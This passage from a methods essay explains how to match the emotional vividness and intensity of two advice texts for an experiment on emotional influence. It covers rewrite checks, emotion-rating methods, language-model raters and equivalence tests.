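Their check on the facts is also too lenient for this purpose. A language model scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 for preserving the facts, and a 3 was enough to pass, even though the scoring guide allows a 3 to have one or two minor details added or missing. Vivid rewrites averaged 4.92. But in the original version of one example that received full marks, a judge who learns of a new Supreme Court ruling "must stop immediately". In the rewrite, the judge halts in mid-sentence, so a duty has become something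 that has already happened.

The sample texts have a milder form of this problem. The vivid versions describe the suppers and the payslip as if they were happening, while the flat versions use "would". This is true for both options, so the matched text doesn't favour either, but some of the matched shift could come from the vivid versions sounding more certain.

Rewrites will never be perfect. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language models that act as judges, divides the difference between two versions of a text into the intended change, accidental changes to the content, other unintended changes, and noise. The unintended changes, including those to the content, don't have to be zero, but they should be small compared with the intended change. That standard is hard to meet when the effect of interest is 5 percentage points.

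### Loaded words, images and stories

The rules don't specify which technique makes a text moving. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) compared four. They had eight language models add emotion to short arguments that each contained a logical fallacy, such as a sweeping conclusion from one case. Loaded words have strong good or bad connotations, like "heartbreakingly". Vivid language replaces plain words more broadly with sensory or emotional ones. Imagery adds a sentence that evokes a mental picture, and storytelling adds a personal anecdote. Two students then judged a sample of 200 rewrites, roughly 50 for each technique.

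| Technique | Words added | Reasoning preserved | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded words | 4.5 | 87% | 95% |
| Vivid language | 8.6 | 74% | 96% |
| Imagery | 19.8 | 99% | 77% |
| Storytelling | 24.5 | 94% | 87% |

Vivid language read most smoothly but changed the reasoning in about a quarter of cases, because the model replaced words the argument depended on. In one rewrite, a church "involved" in a cover-up became "complicit". Imagery almost never damaged the reasoning, since the original sentence stayed in place, but the added image often fitted badly. The best compromise for a matched text is to state the fact in its own sentence and put the image beside it. Both vivid samples present the drawback this way. They describe the dark flat and the soup, then state plainly that the user lives alone.

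Loaded words are the easiest to add and the worst choice for a control, because they pass judgement on an option. They also sound out of place in a sentence that has no feeling to heighten. *RATE* (2024), a study of the models that score AI answers, describes a language model changing the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes. The rewritten question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Loaded words could sound just as odd in an option that offers a pay rise of 20 per cent.

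Chen and colleagues' main finding is that readers were worse at identifying fallacies in arguments that had been rewritten to be emotional. Three readers judged which fallacy, if any, each of 200 original arguments and 800 emotional rewrites contained. The study left out rewrites using vivid language because they had too often damaged the argument's reasoning. Readers' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed fallacies and false alarms, was 0.563 for the originals and on average 14.5 per cent lower for the rewrites (0.505 with imagery, 0.473 with loaded words and 0.468 with stories). Yet readers found the rewrites barely more convincing, and in nearly half of all judgements they reported feeling no emotion.

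Chen and colleagues had no group that read unemotional paraphrases, so part of the drop may come from the rewriting itself. If the emotional wording caused the rest, a tester should use the same technique for both options. Otherwise readers might examine the reasons for one option more carefully than the reasons for the other, even if the two texts are equally moving.

Psychologists who write clinical vignettes, short scenes meant to evoke a particular emotion, can avoid loaded words altogether by describing a situation and what people do in it without naming the feeling. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote 96 such vignettes to test whether language models detect emotion without emotional vocabulary. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a photograph and a small urn. A search for emotional keywords found none in most of the vignettes, but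 the internal activity of six small language models distinguished the vignettes from neutral texts almost perfectly.

This technique suits advice because naming a feeling adds a claim. "You will be lonely in the new city" is a prediction about the user that isn't on the list of facts. A description of eating soup from the pan lets the user find the evening lonely or peaceful. The technique's effect is also less certain, because Keeman wrote all the vignettes alone and had no panel of readers confirm that people feel what each one is meant to evoke.

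### Matching the relevance of the images

Two texts can be equally vivid and still affect readers differently. Stephen Smith and David Shaffer showed this in two experiments, reported in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (2000). In the first, 45 students each read one of three messages against smoking, drinking and overeating. One message was pallid and two were vivid, but only one of the vivid messages had imagery that supported the argument. On drinking and driving, the pallid message stated that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid message spoke of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and the other had reactions slowing "to a snail's pace". Three minutes later, the students wrote down all the arguments they could remember.

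| Message | Vividness, from 1 to 9 | Arguments recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Pallid | 6.40 | 4.17 |
| Vivid, imagery doesn't fit | 7.93 | 4.18 |
| Vivid, imagery fits | 8.07 | 6.46 |

The two vivid messages were about equally vivid, but students who read the one with fitting imagery remembered over two more arguments. Those who read the other remembered no more than the pallid group. Smith and Shaffer call the imagery in that other message incongruent, but "irrelevant" would be more accurate, since a snail, for example, has nothing to do with health. In a pretest with 23 other people, the two vivid messages produced about equally few images that contradicted the argument, and the incongruent message differed mainly in producing more neutral images.

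The size of this gap is very uncertain because each group had only 14 or 15 students. The messages also differed in more than imagery. The pallid one cites surveys showing that the number of smokers had fallen, which neither vivid message mentions, so the set of three would have failed a check against a list of facts.

The second experiment measured how carefully people weighed the arguments. Smith and Shaffer gave 288 students a message claiming that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, with either strong or weak arguments, and asked them to rate their attitude on a 9-point scale. Readers who weigh the arguments should favour the claim much more after strong arguments than after weak ones. One vivid message used imagery that fit the claim, portraying the people who call in threats as "zit-faced bozos" looking for a thrill, which makes ignoring them seem reasonable. The other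 vivid message called them "foaming martyrs", an image that would probably make passengers want to be warned.

| Message | Vividness | After weak arguments | After strong arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallid | 4.61 | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, imagery doesn't fit | 5.66 | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
| Vivid, imagery fits | 5.68 | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

The two vivid messages were again nearly equal in vividness, but the gap between strong and weak arguments was more than twice as large when the imagery fitted, a statistically significant difference. The pallid message fell between them, and the article's text and table are inconsistent about whether it differed significantly from the message with ill-fitting imagery. The effect appeared mainly among students who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, though the difference between them and the other students fell just short of significance.

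These two experiments show that material rated equally vivid can still differ greatly in how well people remember and weigh the reasons it gives. They don't prove that irrelevant images would distort a choice, because relevance made no detectable difference in Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis. Still, if the job's images fitted its facts and the parent's did not, readers might choose the job simply because they remembered why it was good, so the tester should match relevance as well as vividness.

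In practice, this means listing each image with the fact it supports and replacing any image that supports none. The nameplate shows that the user's title hasn't changed, and the soup from the pan shows an evening alone. A fox on the fire escape might be just as vivid as the soup, but it wouldn't help the user decide whether to move.

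## Measuring emotional intensity

Only readers can tell the tester whether the dark flat and the soup feel as bleak as the nameplate and the scratched desk. Before asking them, the tester has to decide whether readers should rate the emotion the text expresses or the emotion they feel.

### Expressed and evoked emotion

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) separates four things that an emotion rating can describe: what the author felt, what the author expressed, what readers think the author felt, and what readers feel themselves. Most emotion-labeled text datasets record what the author expressed. According to *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), a sentence can name an emotion, imply a character's state, or provoke a response in the reader, and guidelines for raters rarely specify which of these counts.

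The emotion a writer feels can differ greatly from the emotion a reader feels. *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) gives the example "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final", which a journalist may write without emotion but few Italian or French readers would take calmly.

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked raters only about expressed emotion in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They changed a language model's tone with style vectors, which are patterns of internal activity computed from emotional texts and added to the model's own activity as it writes. 190 people rated the resulting texts from 0 to 7 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The instructions asked for the intensity they would "assign to the following text", which was meant to keep their own feelings out of the rating. When the researchers steered the model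 towards fear, the average fear rating rose from 0.85 without steering to 4.80 at the strongest setting. The raters noticed the fear in the text, but the study doesn't show that any of them felt afraid.

Such a rating could overstate or understate the emotion that advice evokes. "We are thrilled to welcome you to the team" expresses joy but may not move the user. The soup from the pan names no feeling, yet it may make the new life look unbearable. Emotion can sway a choice in this way only if the reader feels it, so a test of influence has to measure evoked emotion. A warm tone can also hint at what the assistant recommends, but the questions about readers' beliefs cover that.

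Ratings of evoked emotion can be as reliable as ratings of the writer's emotion. Buechel and Hahn collected five ratings of the writer's emotion and five of the reader's for each of about 10,000 sentences. On average, a rater's valence scores correlated 0.74 with the sentence averages for the reader's emotion and 0.70 for the writer's. However, raters had to predict what an average reader would feel. *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked for the feeling "evoked in you", which is better for this purpose. The tester should also ask raters to imagine being the user, because one's own mother eating alone is more moving than a stranger's.

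### Rating scales

Many studies measure valence and arousal with the Self-Assessment Manikin, rows of cartoon figures that run from unhappy to happy and from calm to excited. Raters mark the figure closest to their feeling, usually on a scale of five or nine points.

Valence and arousal don't combine into intensity in any simple way. Buechel and Hahn measured how emotional a sentence is by its average distance from the neutral midpoint, which scores a very calming sentence as high as a very exciting one. This method also fails when feelings are mixed. Each sample text has one benefit and one drawback, so a reader who is touched by the supper and depressed by the nameplate may mark the middle of the valence scale, as a reader who felt nothing would. Having readers rate the strength of their pleasant and unpleasant feelings on two separate scales avoids this problem.

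Arousal is also hard to measure reliably. Su and colleagues had 81 adults read literary excerpts in seven short segments and rate their feelings after each. A typical reader's valence ratings correlated 0.52 with the other readers' average, but the arousal ratings correlated only 0.27. Average arousal also rose from 5.03 after the first segment to 5.71 after the sixth, on a scale from 1 to 9. If advice has a similar effect, the option read second will seem more exciting, so the tester should randomise the order in which raters read the options.

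With separate scales for each emotion, like those Diallo and colleagues used, a tester can see that the parent text evokes sadness and the job text fear, a difference that valence alone would not show. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they agree no better than chance.

| Emotion | One rater | Average of ten raters |
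|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Joy | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Fear | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Anger | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Sadness | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Surprise | 0.05 | 0.28 |

A standard formula gives the number of raters, *k*, needed to reach a target reliability *R* when one rater has reliability *r*:

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *R*)]

A reliability of 0.9 would take about 12 raters for disgust and 29 for sadness. These figures are for expressed emotion in texts that ranged from neutral to heavily emotional. Texts written to match in intensity differ far less, so telling them apart takes more raters.

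A tester shouldn't simply add up the six scores. When Diallo and colleagues steered a text towards anger, people also rated it higher for disgust and sadness, so a sum would count much of the same unpleasant feeling several times. Four of the six emotions are unpleasant and only joy is clearly pleasant, so a sum would also make a frightening option look more intense than an equally moving happy one. The list also leaves out guilt, tenderness and pride, which may matter most to someone choosing between a parent and a career.

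### Best–worst scaling

In best–worst scaling, raters compare texts instead of giving each one a number. They see four texts and pick the one that moved them most and the one that moved them least. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that these two picks determine the order of five of the six possible pairs. If A is the most moving and D the least, only the order of B and C is unknown.

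The score for a text is:

*score* = (times picked as most − times picked as least) ÷ times shown

Suppose the tester writes twenty passages, puts each one into eight sets of four, and has ten readers pick the most and least moving passage in every set. Each passage then appears 80 times. If readers pick an office passage as the most moving 36 times and the least moving 12 times, it scores (36 − 12) ÷ 80 = 0.30. A kitchen passage picked as the most moving 44 times and the least moving 8 times scores 0.45, so the tester should look for a stronger office passage or a milder kitchen one.

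Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 English words and short phrases. They collected the same number of judgements for each method, split them randomly in half and correlated the two resulting rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30 per cent of the judgements that the rating scale needed. Its advantage was much larger for difficult items. For pleasant phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale.

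Ratings also varied within the same person. When people rated a word or phrase a second time, minutes or days later, they gave a different number 37 per cent of the time, and the changed ratings differed from the originals by an average of 1.27 points.

This evidence is about how positive words and phrases are, so it only indirectly supports using the method on passages of advice. The WASSA researchers did use the method to measure emotional intensity in whole tweets. In another field, *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that people who compared pieces of work recovered the intended order of quality better than people who scored them with a rubric, and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7.

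However, the scores are relative. The least dull of twenty dull passages would still score highly, so the tester can't tell from the score alone whether anyone felt anything. Feelings from one passage can also carry over into the next when someone reads four in a row.

### Word lexicons

An emotion lexicon is a list of words with average human ratings. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, lists one with valence and arousal scores for about 20,000 English terms, another for about 14,000, and a third with intensity scores for eight emotions. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) describes the best-known concreteness list, which covers some 37,000 words. At least 25 people rated each word from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete).

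Some of these ratings record evoked emotion. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) quotes the instructions for the list of 14,000 words, which told raters to report "how you felt while reading each word". The problem is turning word ratings into a score for a whole text. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) used the usual method, which in effect averages the word scores, weighting each by the word's share of the text.

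Averaging the scores of individual words misses negation. Suppose a lexicon that runs from −1 to 1 gives "fall" −0.4 and "harm" −0.8 and has no entry for the other words. "The fall did not harm her" and "The fall did harm her" then both average −0.6, though people would read the first as good news and the second as bad. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) reports a human score of 0.19, slightly pleasant, for "did not harm." Across 71 phrases, negating an unpleasant word raised its score by 0.79 on average. The lexicon also ignores context. The same sentence could bring overwhelming relief to a son whose calls have gone unanswered all night and mean little to a stranger.

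*Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* (2020) compared two independent sets of English ratings and found that they correlated 0.95 for valence but only 0.76 for arousal. *Ousiometrics* (2021) found that valence and arousal are negatively correlated in the largest lexicon of this kind, so unpleasant words tend to have higher arousal scores. Matching a happy option and a sad one on arousal could therefore end up requiring more exciting words for the happy one.

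A lexicon average works better for concreteness than for emotional intensity, since a negated phrase like "there is no soup" still mentions soup. Idioms can distort the average, because "cold feet" would count as two concrete words. But the calculation is free and gives the same result every time, so it is a useful first check for whether one option is worded much more abstractly than the other.

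### Imagery, absorption and the body

Imagery needs its own question. In the simplest version, readers rate from 1 to 9 how clear a picture the description created. Questionnaires about a person's general ability to form mental images serve another purpose, because they produce a score for each reader rather than each text.

Researchers who study fiction measure absorption, the sense of being drawn into a story. In the best-known scale, published by psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock in 2000, readers rate statements about picturing the events, being emotionally affected and wanting to know the ending. The total mixes imagery, attention and emotion, so two texts can get the same total for different reasons. Readers also have little time to become absorbed in sixty words about a new desk.

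Physiological measures don't rely on what people report. Skin sweat increases with arousal in both fear and delight, so it can't distinguish a frightening option from a thrilling one. Brain activity may carry information about valence. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed EEG recordings from 123 people who watched 28 emotional videos. A simple statistical model used these recordings to predict how pleasant or unpleasant each video was, as measured by a direction they had extracted from a language model (*r* = 0.80). This result concerned valence in a whole group watching videos, so it gives little reason to expect a usable measure of intensity for a few sentences of advice. The equipment would also make it difficult to test hundreds of texts.

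### Language models as raters

Language models can also rate texts, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that they rate valence well and arousal less reliably. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o rated photographs that large groups of people had already rated. In *REGARD* (2026), Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues had two models score 300 short descriptions of people, places and events in the former Soviet Union, and compared the scores with those of three people per text. Su and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol the same excerpts as their readers, one segment at a time.

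| Correlation between | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and people, photographs | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Average of two models and people, short descriptions (Chetvergov and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6-sol and people, literary excerpts (Su and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The materials and calculations differ, so the rows aren't a ranking of models. GPT-5.6-sol tracked the readers' average more closely than a typical individual reader did, partly because averaging removes personal quirks. But a formula that used only a segment's position in the excerpt reached 0.47 for arousal, so much of the model's success on arousal could come from applying the general pattern that stories grow more intense as they go on.

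Arousal probably depends more on the situation than on the words. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal representations of single words with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. People also agree less about arousal than about valence, so the average human rating is less certain.

Chetvergov and colleagues found that the models they used as judges reacted to emphatic wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models gave an arousal score of 0.50 to a text about the scientist Lotfi Zadeh that used phrases about an enormous contribution and new horizons, while people gave it 0.25. The task was to rate how the text portrayed its subject, so these scores again measure expressed emotion. In the job-or-parent case, a similar tendency would make a model overrate "an exciting opportunity" and underrate soup from the pan.

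Ratings also differ from model to model. Kriegmair and Wulff had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 qualities. They separated the variation common to all the models from each model's general tendency to rate high or low and from its idiosyncratic ratings of particular words. These idiosyncratic ratings made up 4.8 per cent of the variation for valence and 22.6 per cent for arousal. Concreteness ratings were largely consistent across models, so the choice of model matters less there. A tester who uses only one model to match texts on arousal risks matching them to that model's idiosyncrasies.

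Models also tend to use only a few of the available numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested them on political texts, including survey answers that expressed fear of immigration. One model gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 on a nine-point scale for negativity. Two texts can then get the same score even though one is clearly stronger. Asking the model to compare pairs of texts gave better results, and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, worked better still. If a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on 6, 20 per cent on 7 and 10 per cent on 8, the weighted score is 6.4.

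If a provider doesn't show these probabilities, the tester can ask the same question several times and average the answers. For all ten of Kriegmair and Wulff's models, the average of five varied answers agreed better with human ratings than one fixed answer did, though the correlation rose by only 0.03 on average.

High correlations can also give false confidence because they come from materials that differ a great deal. A model that can tell an earthquake from a folk festival may still be unable to tell which of two carefully matched passages is more moving. The tester should therefore use models to narrow down the candidates and people to judge the final texts. The model that rates the candidates should not be the one that wrote them, because it may favour its own style.

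### Comparing fear with joy

Even with perfect raters, it isn't obvious what it means for a frightening description and a joyful one to be equally intense. A valence scale from −4 to 4 puts −3 and 3 at the same distance from zero, but readers who give those ratings haven't necessarily compared the two feelings. They may have judged the fear against other fears and the joy against other joys.

When people choose between gambles for money, they typically give losses about twice the weight of equal gains. But when a study asked people how winning or losing various sums would feel, they rated gains and losses about equally strongly. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) discusses one explanation, that people have to compare gains with losses when they choose, but not when they rate each one separately.

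Marks and Vollberg then gave language models the same kind of task. The models rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). When each outcome came in a separate prompt, eight of nine chat models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, and the ninth did so for sums above about £2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 or more near the top of the scale, but equal losses only about halfway from zero to the bottom. The models were also insensitive to the size of the sum. Gemini's average rating for wins of up to £2 was already about three quarters of the maximum.

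When two of the models rated all the outcomes together in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. The advantage for gains disappeared in GPT-5-nano and turned into a slight advantage for losses in Kimi K2.5.

The sums were small, and the models answered as if the money were their own, so the results may not carry over to predicting what readers feel about their families. But they suggest a risk in rating texts separately. Suppose a tester has a model rate a joyful job text and a frightening parent text in separate prompts, then rewrites them until the scores match. If the model overrates joy, the parent text will end up more intense for human readers than the job text. Rating the options side by side is safer, and closer to how a reader choosing between them would see them.

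People also use rating scales differently. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that one person may give the word "good" a 7 and another an 8, and that many people favour one part of the scale. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk, who studied taste and pain, argued that a label such as "very strong" takes its meaning from a person's own strongest experiences, so two people can choose the same label for feelings of different intensity.

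If the same people rate both options, much of this difference between individuals cancels out. But a person may use the same label differently for different subjects. A payslip can be "very moving" by the standards of payslips and still move the reader less than a mother's supper rated "fairly moving". Most readers would shift their ratings in the same direction, so averaging wouldn't remove this bias. To address this problem, Bartoshuk defined the top of the scale as the strongest sensation of any kind. A tester can similarly define 100 as the strongest feeling of any kind that the rater has ever had.

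The tester often doesn't have to equate fear and joy. Because the template gives each option one benefit and one drawback, the tester can compare pleasant feelings with pleasant ones and unpleasant with unpleasant. In an invented example, the job text scores 60 for pleasant feelings and 20 for unpleasant ones, and the parent text scores 35 and 40. If both kinds count equally, the job text is more intense, by 80 to 75. If unpleasant feelings count double, as losses roughly do in choices, the parent text is more intense, by 115 to 100. To match totals, the tester would have to choose a weight that research hasn't yet established. If both texts score 50 for pleasant feelings and 30 for unpleasant ones, they match whatever the weight.

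### A minimal set of measures

Four measures cover what the tester needs to know about a pair of texts.

| Measure | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Strength of pleasant and of unpleasant feelings evoked by each option, on two scales from 0 to 100 | Mixed feelings don't cancel out, and the tester can compare like with like. |
| Which option's description moved the reader more, whatever the feeling | A direct comparison depends less on how people use numbers and labels. |
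| How clear a picture each description created, from 1 to 9 | A description can be full of images without evoking much feeling. |
| Average concreteness of each description, from a word lexicon | It costs nothing and can reveal an imbalance before anyone reads the texts. |

Participants in the choice experiment shouldn't provide the ratings, because reporting a feeling may change how it influences their choice. The raters should read both options in random order, imagine being the user, and report their own feelings. For a large collection, the tester can first have two or more language models compare candidate passages in pairs, in both orders, and then check a sample of the models' verdicts against human ones.

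A separate arousal scale is worth adding when one option involves danger or urgency, because an alarming text may lead the user to decide sooner than an equally intense sad one. Readers agree little about arousal, so this scale will need more raters than the others.

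## Checking that the versions match

Suppose 20 people rate how clear a picture the vivid job text creates, from 1 to 9, and another 20 rate the vivid parent text. The averages differ by 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant, so the tester might report that the texts match. But if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, a difference between so few raters must reach about 0.96 points to be significant, so texts almost a whole point apart would pass. Smith and Shaffer had only 23 readers when they compared the images in their vivid messages.

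### Why a non-significant difference is not a match

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference between the texts. With few raters, almost no result would be surprising enough to count as evidence of a difference, so a weaker pretest makes it easier for the texts to pass as matched.

Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, looked for this mistake in *Brain & Language* articles from 2011 to early 2013. They found 86 articles that reported known properties of their materials or participants, such as word length. In 58 of these, the researchers ran significance tests on the properties, and in 47 of the 58 they took a non-significant result to mean that the groups matched. The mistake is also common outside matching. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an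 effect's absence in psychology*, read 599 articles from ten journals that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that in 76 to 85 per cent of such articles, the researchers treat the finding as showing no effect, and that in only 4 to 8 per cent do they raise the possibility that the study missed a real one.

Sassenhagen and Alday also object that researchers often run statistical tests on quantities that aren't uncertain. The average concreteness of each finished text, calculated from a word lexicon, is a fact about that text, so the tester should just compare the two numbers. Ratings do need a statistical test, because the raters stand in for the readers who will later make the choice, and another group of raters would give somewhat different averages. That test must be able to provide evidence of similarity.

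### Two one-sided tests

Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, argue for reversing the starting assumption. The researcher presumes that the groups differ and has to show that they don't differ by much. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. For two groups of *n* raters, the calculation is:

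*standard error* = *standard deviation* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

*t*₁ = (*difference* + *margin*) ÷ *standard error*

*t*₂ = (*difference* − *margin*) ÷ *standard error*

The first test checks whether the data rule out a true difference at or below minus the margin, and the second checks whether they rule out one at or above the margin. The texts count as equivalent only if both tests are significant. Running two tests doesn't require a stricter significance level because, as *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the range at once, so at most one test can give a false positive.

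Checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same decision. The level is 90 per cent because each one-sided test uses the 5 per cent level, so the interval leaves out 5 per cent at each end.

Suppose the job text scores 0.2 points higher than the parent text, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the margin is 0.5.

| Raters per text | 90% interval | *p*, test for a difference | *p*, equivalence test | Result |
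|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −0.25 to 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.14 | Undecided |
| 250 | −0.02 to 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.01 | Equivalent |
| 1,000 | 0.09 to 0.31 | 0.003 | below 0.001 | Different, but by less than the margin |

With 60 raters per text, the difference is far from statistically significant, but it could be as large as 0.65, which is too large to conclude that the texts match. With 250, the confidence interval fits inside the equivalence margin. With 1,000, an ordinary significance test would reject the match because of a difference too small to matter.

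The failure with 60 raters is weak evidence that the texts differ, because even two perfectly matched texts would pass only about 13 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 155 raters per text if the true difference is zero, and about 310 if it is 0.2.

The check takes fewer raters if the same people rate both texts. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5 across people, 70 raters in total are enough for an observed difference of 0.2 to pass the check.

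### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on how much a mismatch would change choices. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives an example of this reasoning from biology. A drug halves the force of a muscle, and researchers want to know whether acidity is responsible. Earlier work suggests that weakening the muscle that much would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so the margin can be set at 0.1.

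For advice, the tester can use the results of the versions with one vivid option:

*margin* = *largest tolerable shift in choices* ÷ *shift in choices per scale point*

In the earlier worked example, making only the job vivid raised the share choosing it from 50 to 64 per cent. Suppose the flat job text scores 4.0 for clarity and the vivid one 7.5. The difference of 3.5 scale points then corresponds to a shift of 14 percentage points, or 4 percentage points per scale point. A tester might accept a shift of 2 percentage points from poor matching, which is less than half of the matched shift of 5 percentage points. The margin would then be 0.5 scale points.

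This assumes that each extra scale point has the same effect on choices and that the clarity rating captures everything that makes the vivid text more persuasive. The 14 points are also an estimate. With 200 readers per version, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 4 to 24 points, and a value of 24 would reduce the margin to 0.29. According to Lakens's figures, a test with a margin of 0.3 needs 429 raters per text to have an 80 per cent chance of passing when the texts are identical.

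Other ways to set a margin are easier but fit this purpose less well. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a method that bases the margin on what people notice. For example, patients with back pain say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, after a change of about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. But a difference in vividness could affect a choice without anyone noticing it.

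Lakens suggests that researchers with no better guide use the smallest effect their sample can reliably rule out. With 100 people per group, that is 0.41 standard deviations, or 0.62 points on the clarity scale. Under this rule, researchers who can only afford a small sample could accept a worse match. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* used a wider margin, 0.6 standard deviations, to declare four versions of a test parallel in response time. On the clarity scale this would be 0.9 points, enough to shift choices by 3.6 percentage points in the example.

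Whatever the method, the tester should fix and justify the margin before seeing the ratings, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) recommends. If that isn't possible, *Testing for equivalence of pre trends in Difference in Differences estimation* (2023) proposes reporting the smallest margin at which the test would have passed. With 60 raters per text, that margin is 0.65. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger differences but don't show that smaller ones are negligible.

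### Several measures at once

The texts have to match on pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and clarity. A tester who requires all three measures to pass doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because if the texts truly differ too much on any one measure, that measure has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, and requiring the other two to pass can only lower the chance of a false match. However, texts that do match will fail more often. If three independent tests each have an 80 per cent chance of passing, all three will pass only 51 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 215 raters per text instead of 155.

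The tester could instead combine the measures. *The Power of Prognosis* (2022) recommends this for checking whether two groups were comparable before a treatment. Its method gives more weight to differences that predict the outcome well, and produces one verdict where separate tests can leave researchers arguing over a mixed set of results. For the job and parent texts, the combined measure would be:

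*predicted tilt* = *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + *b*₃*d*₃

Each *d* is the job text's rating minus the parent text's on one measure, and each *b* is the change in the share choosing the job per point of that difference. Suppose the job text scores 4 points higher for pleasant feelings, with each point raising the share by 0.3 percentage points, and 3 points higher for unpleasant feelings, with each point lowering it by 0.4. These effects cancel, so the predicted tilt from the two measures is zero. But estimating the *b* values requires choice data from many texts, and until the tester has that data, it is safer to require the texts to match on each measure separately.

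### Spread and peak

Two texts can have the same average rating for emotional strength and still affect readers differently. If every rater gives the job text a 5, while half give the parent text a 2 and half give it an 8, both average 5. The parent text may have overwhelmed people with an ailing parent and barely affected others. The tester should therefore plot the ratings and compare their standard deviations as well as their averages.

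Intensity can also vary within a text. Because the template lines up the two descriptions, raters can score them sentence by sentence. These invented averages show what can happen:

| Sentence | Job | Parent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone looks up | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 2. They kept asking, and saved a place | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3. The gain | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 4. The images of the cost | 6 | 3 | 3 |
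| 5. The cost stated plainly | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The averages are equal, but readers may remember only that the mother no longer eats alone. *Testing for equivalence of pre trends* addresses a similar problem in economics, where two groups may follow the same path on average before a policy begins but diverge in particular years. It offers separate limits on the average difference, the largest difference and the root mean square (the square root of the average squared difference). In the table, these measures are 0, 4 and 2.4. The tester can limit the largest difference as well as the average, and rewrite the third sentence of one text until the two texts meet both limits.

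### Several texts per option

The result from a single pair of texts, even a well-matched one, might depend on details such as the soup or the name Priya. Suppose the matched shift varies between sets of texts with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An experiment with one set then estimates the average shift for such texts with a margin of error of about 8 points, however many readers it recruits. With eight sets that present the same facts through different images, the margin falls to about 3 points, plus the usual sampling error from having a limited number of readers.

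Each reader still sees only one version from one set. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend analysing the data with a mixed-effects model, which treats both the readers and the texts as samples from larger groups. If the tester ignores the variation between texts, the results will look more certain than they are.

The tester should choose the sets with one group of raters and check them with another, because the set that scores best among twenty candidates probably did so partly by luck. Testing the same set repeatedly until it passes also makes a false match more likely.

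### What to do with a remaining imbalance

Some difference will always remain. Sassenhagen and Alday advise researchers to match as well as they reasonably can, describe the remaining difference with averages and standardised differences, and include it in the final analysis. In the example with 250 raters per text, the job text is 0.2 scale points clearer. If each scale point adds 4 percentage points to the job's share, this difference would add about 0.8 percentage points, or 1.7 at the upper end of the interval. This imbalance alone could therefore explain a matched shift of 1 percentage point, but not one of 5.

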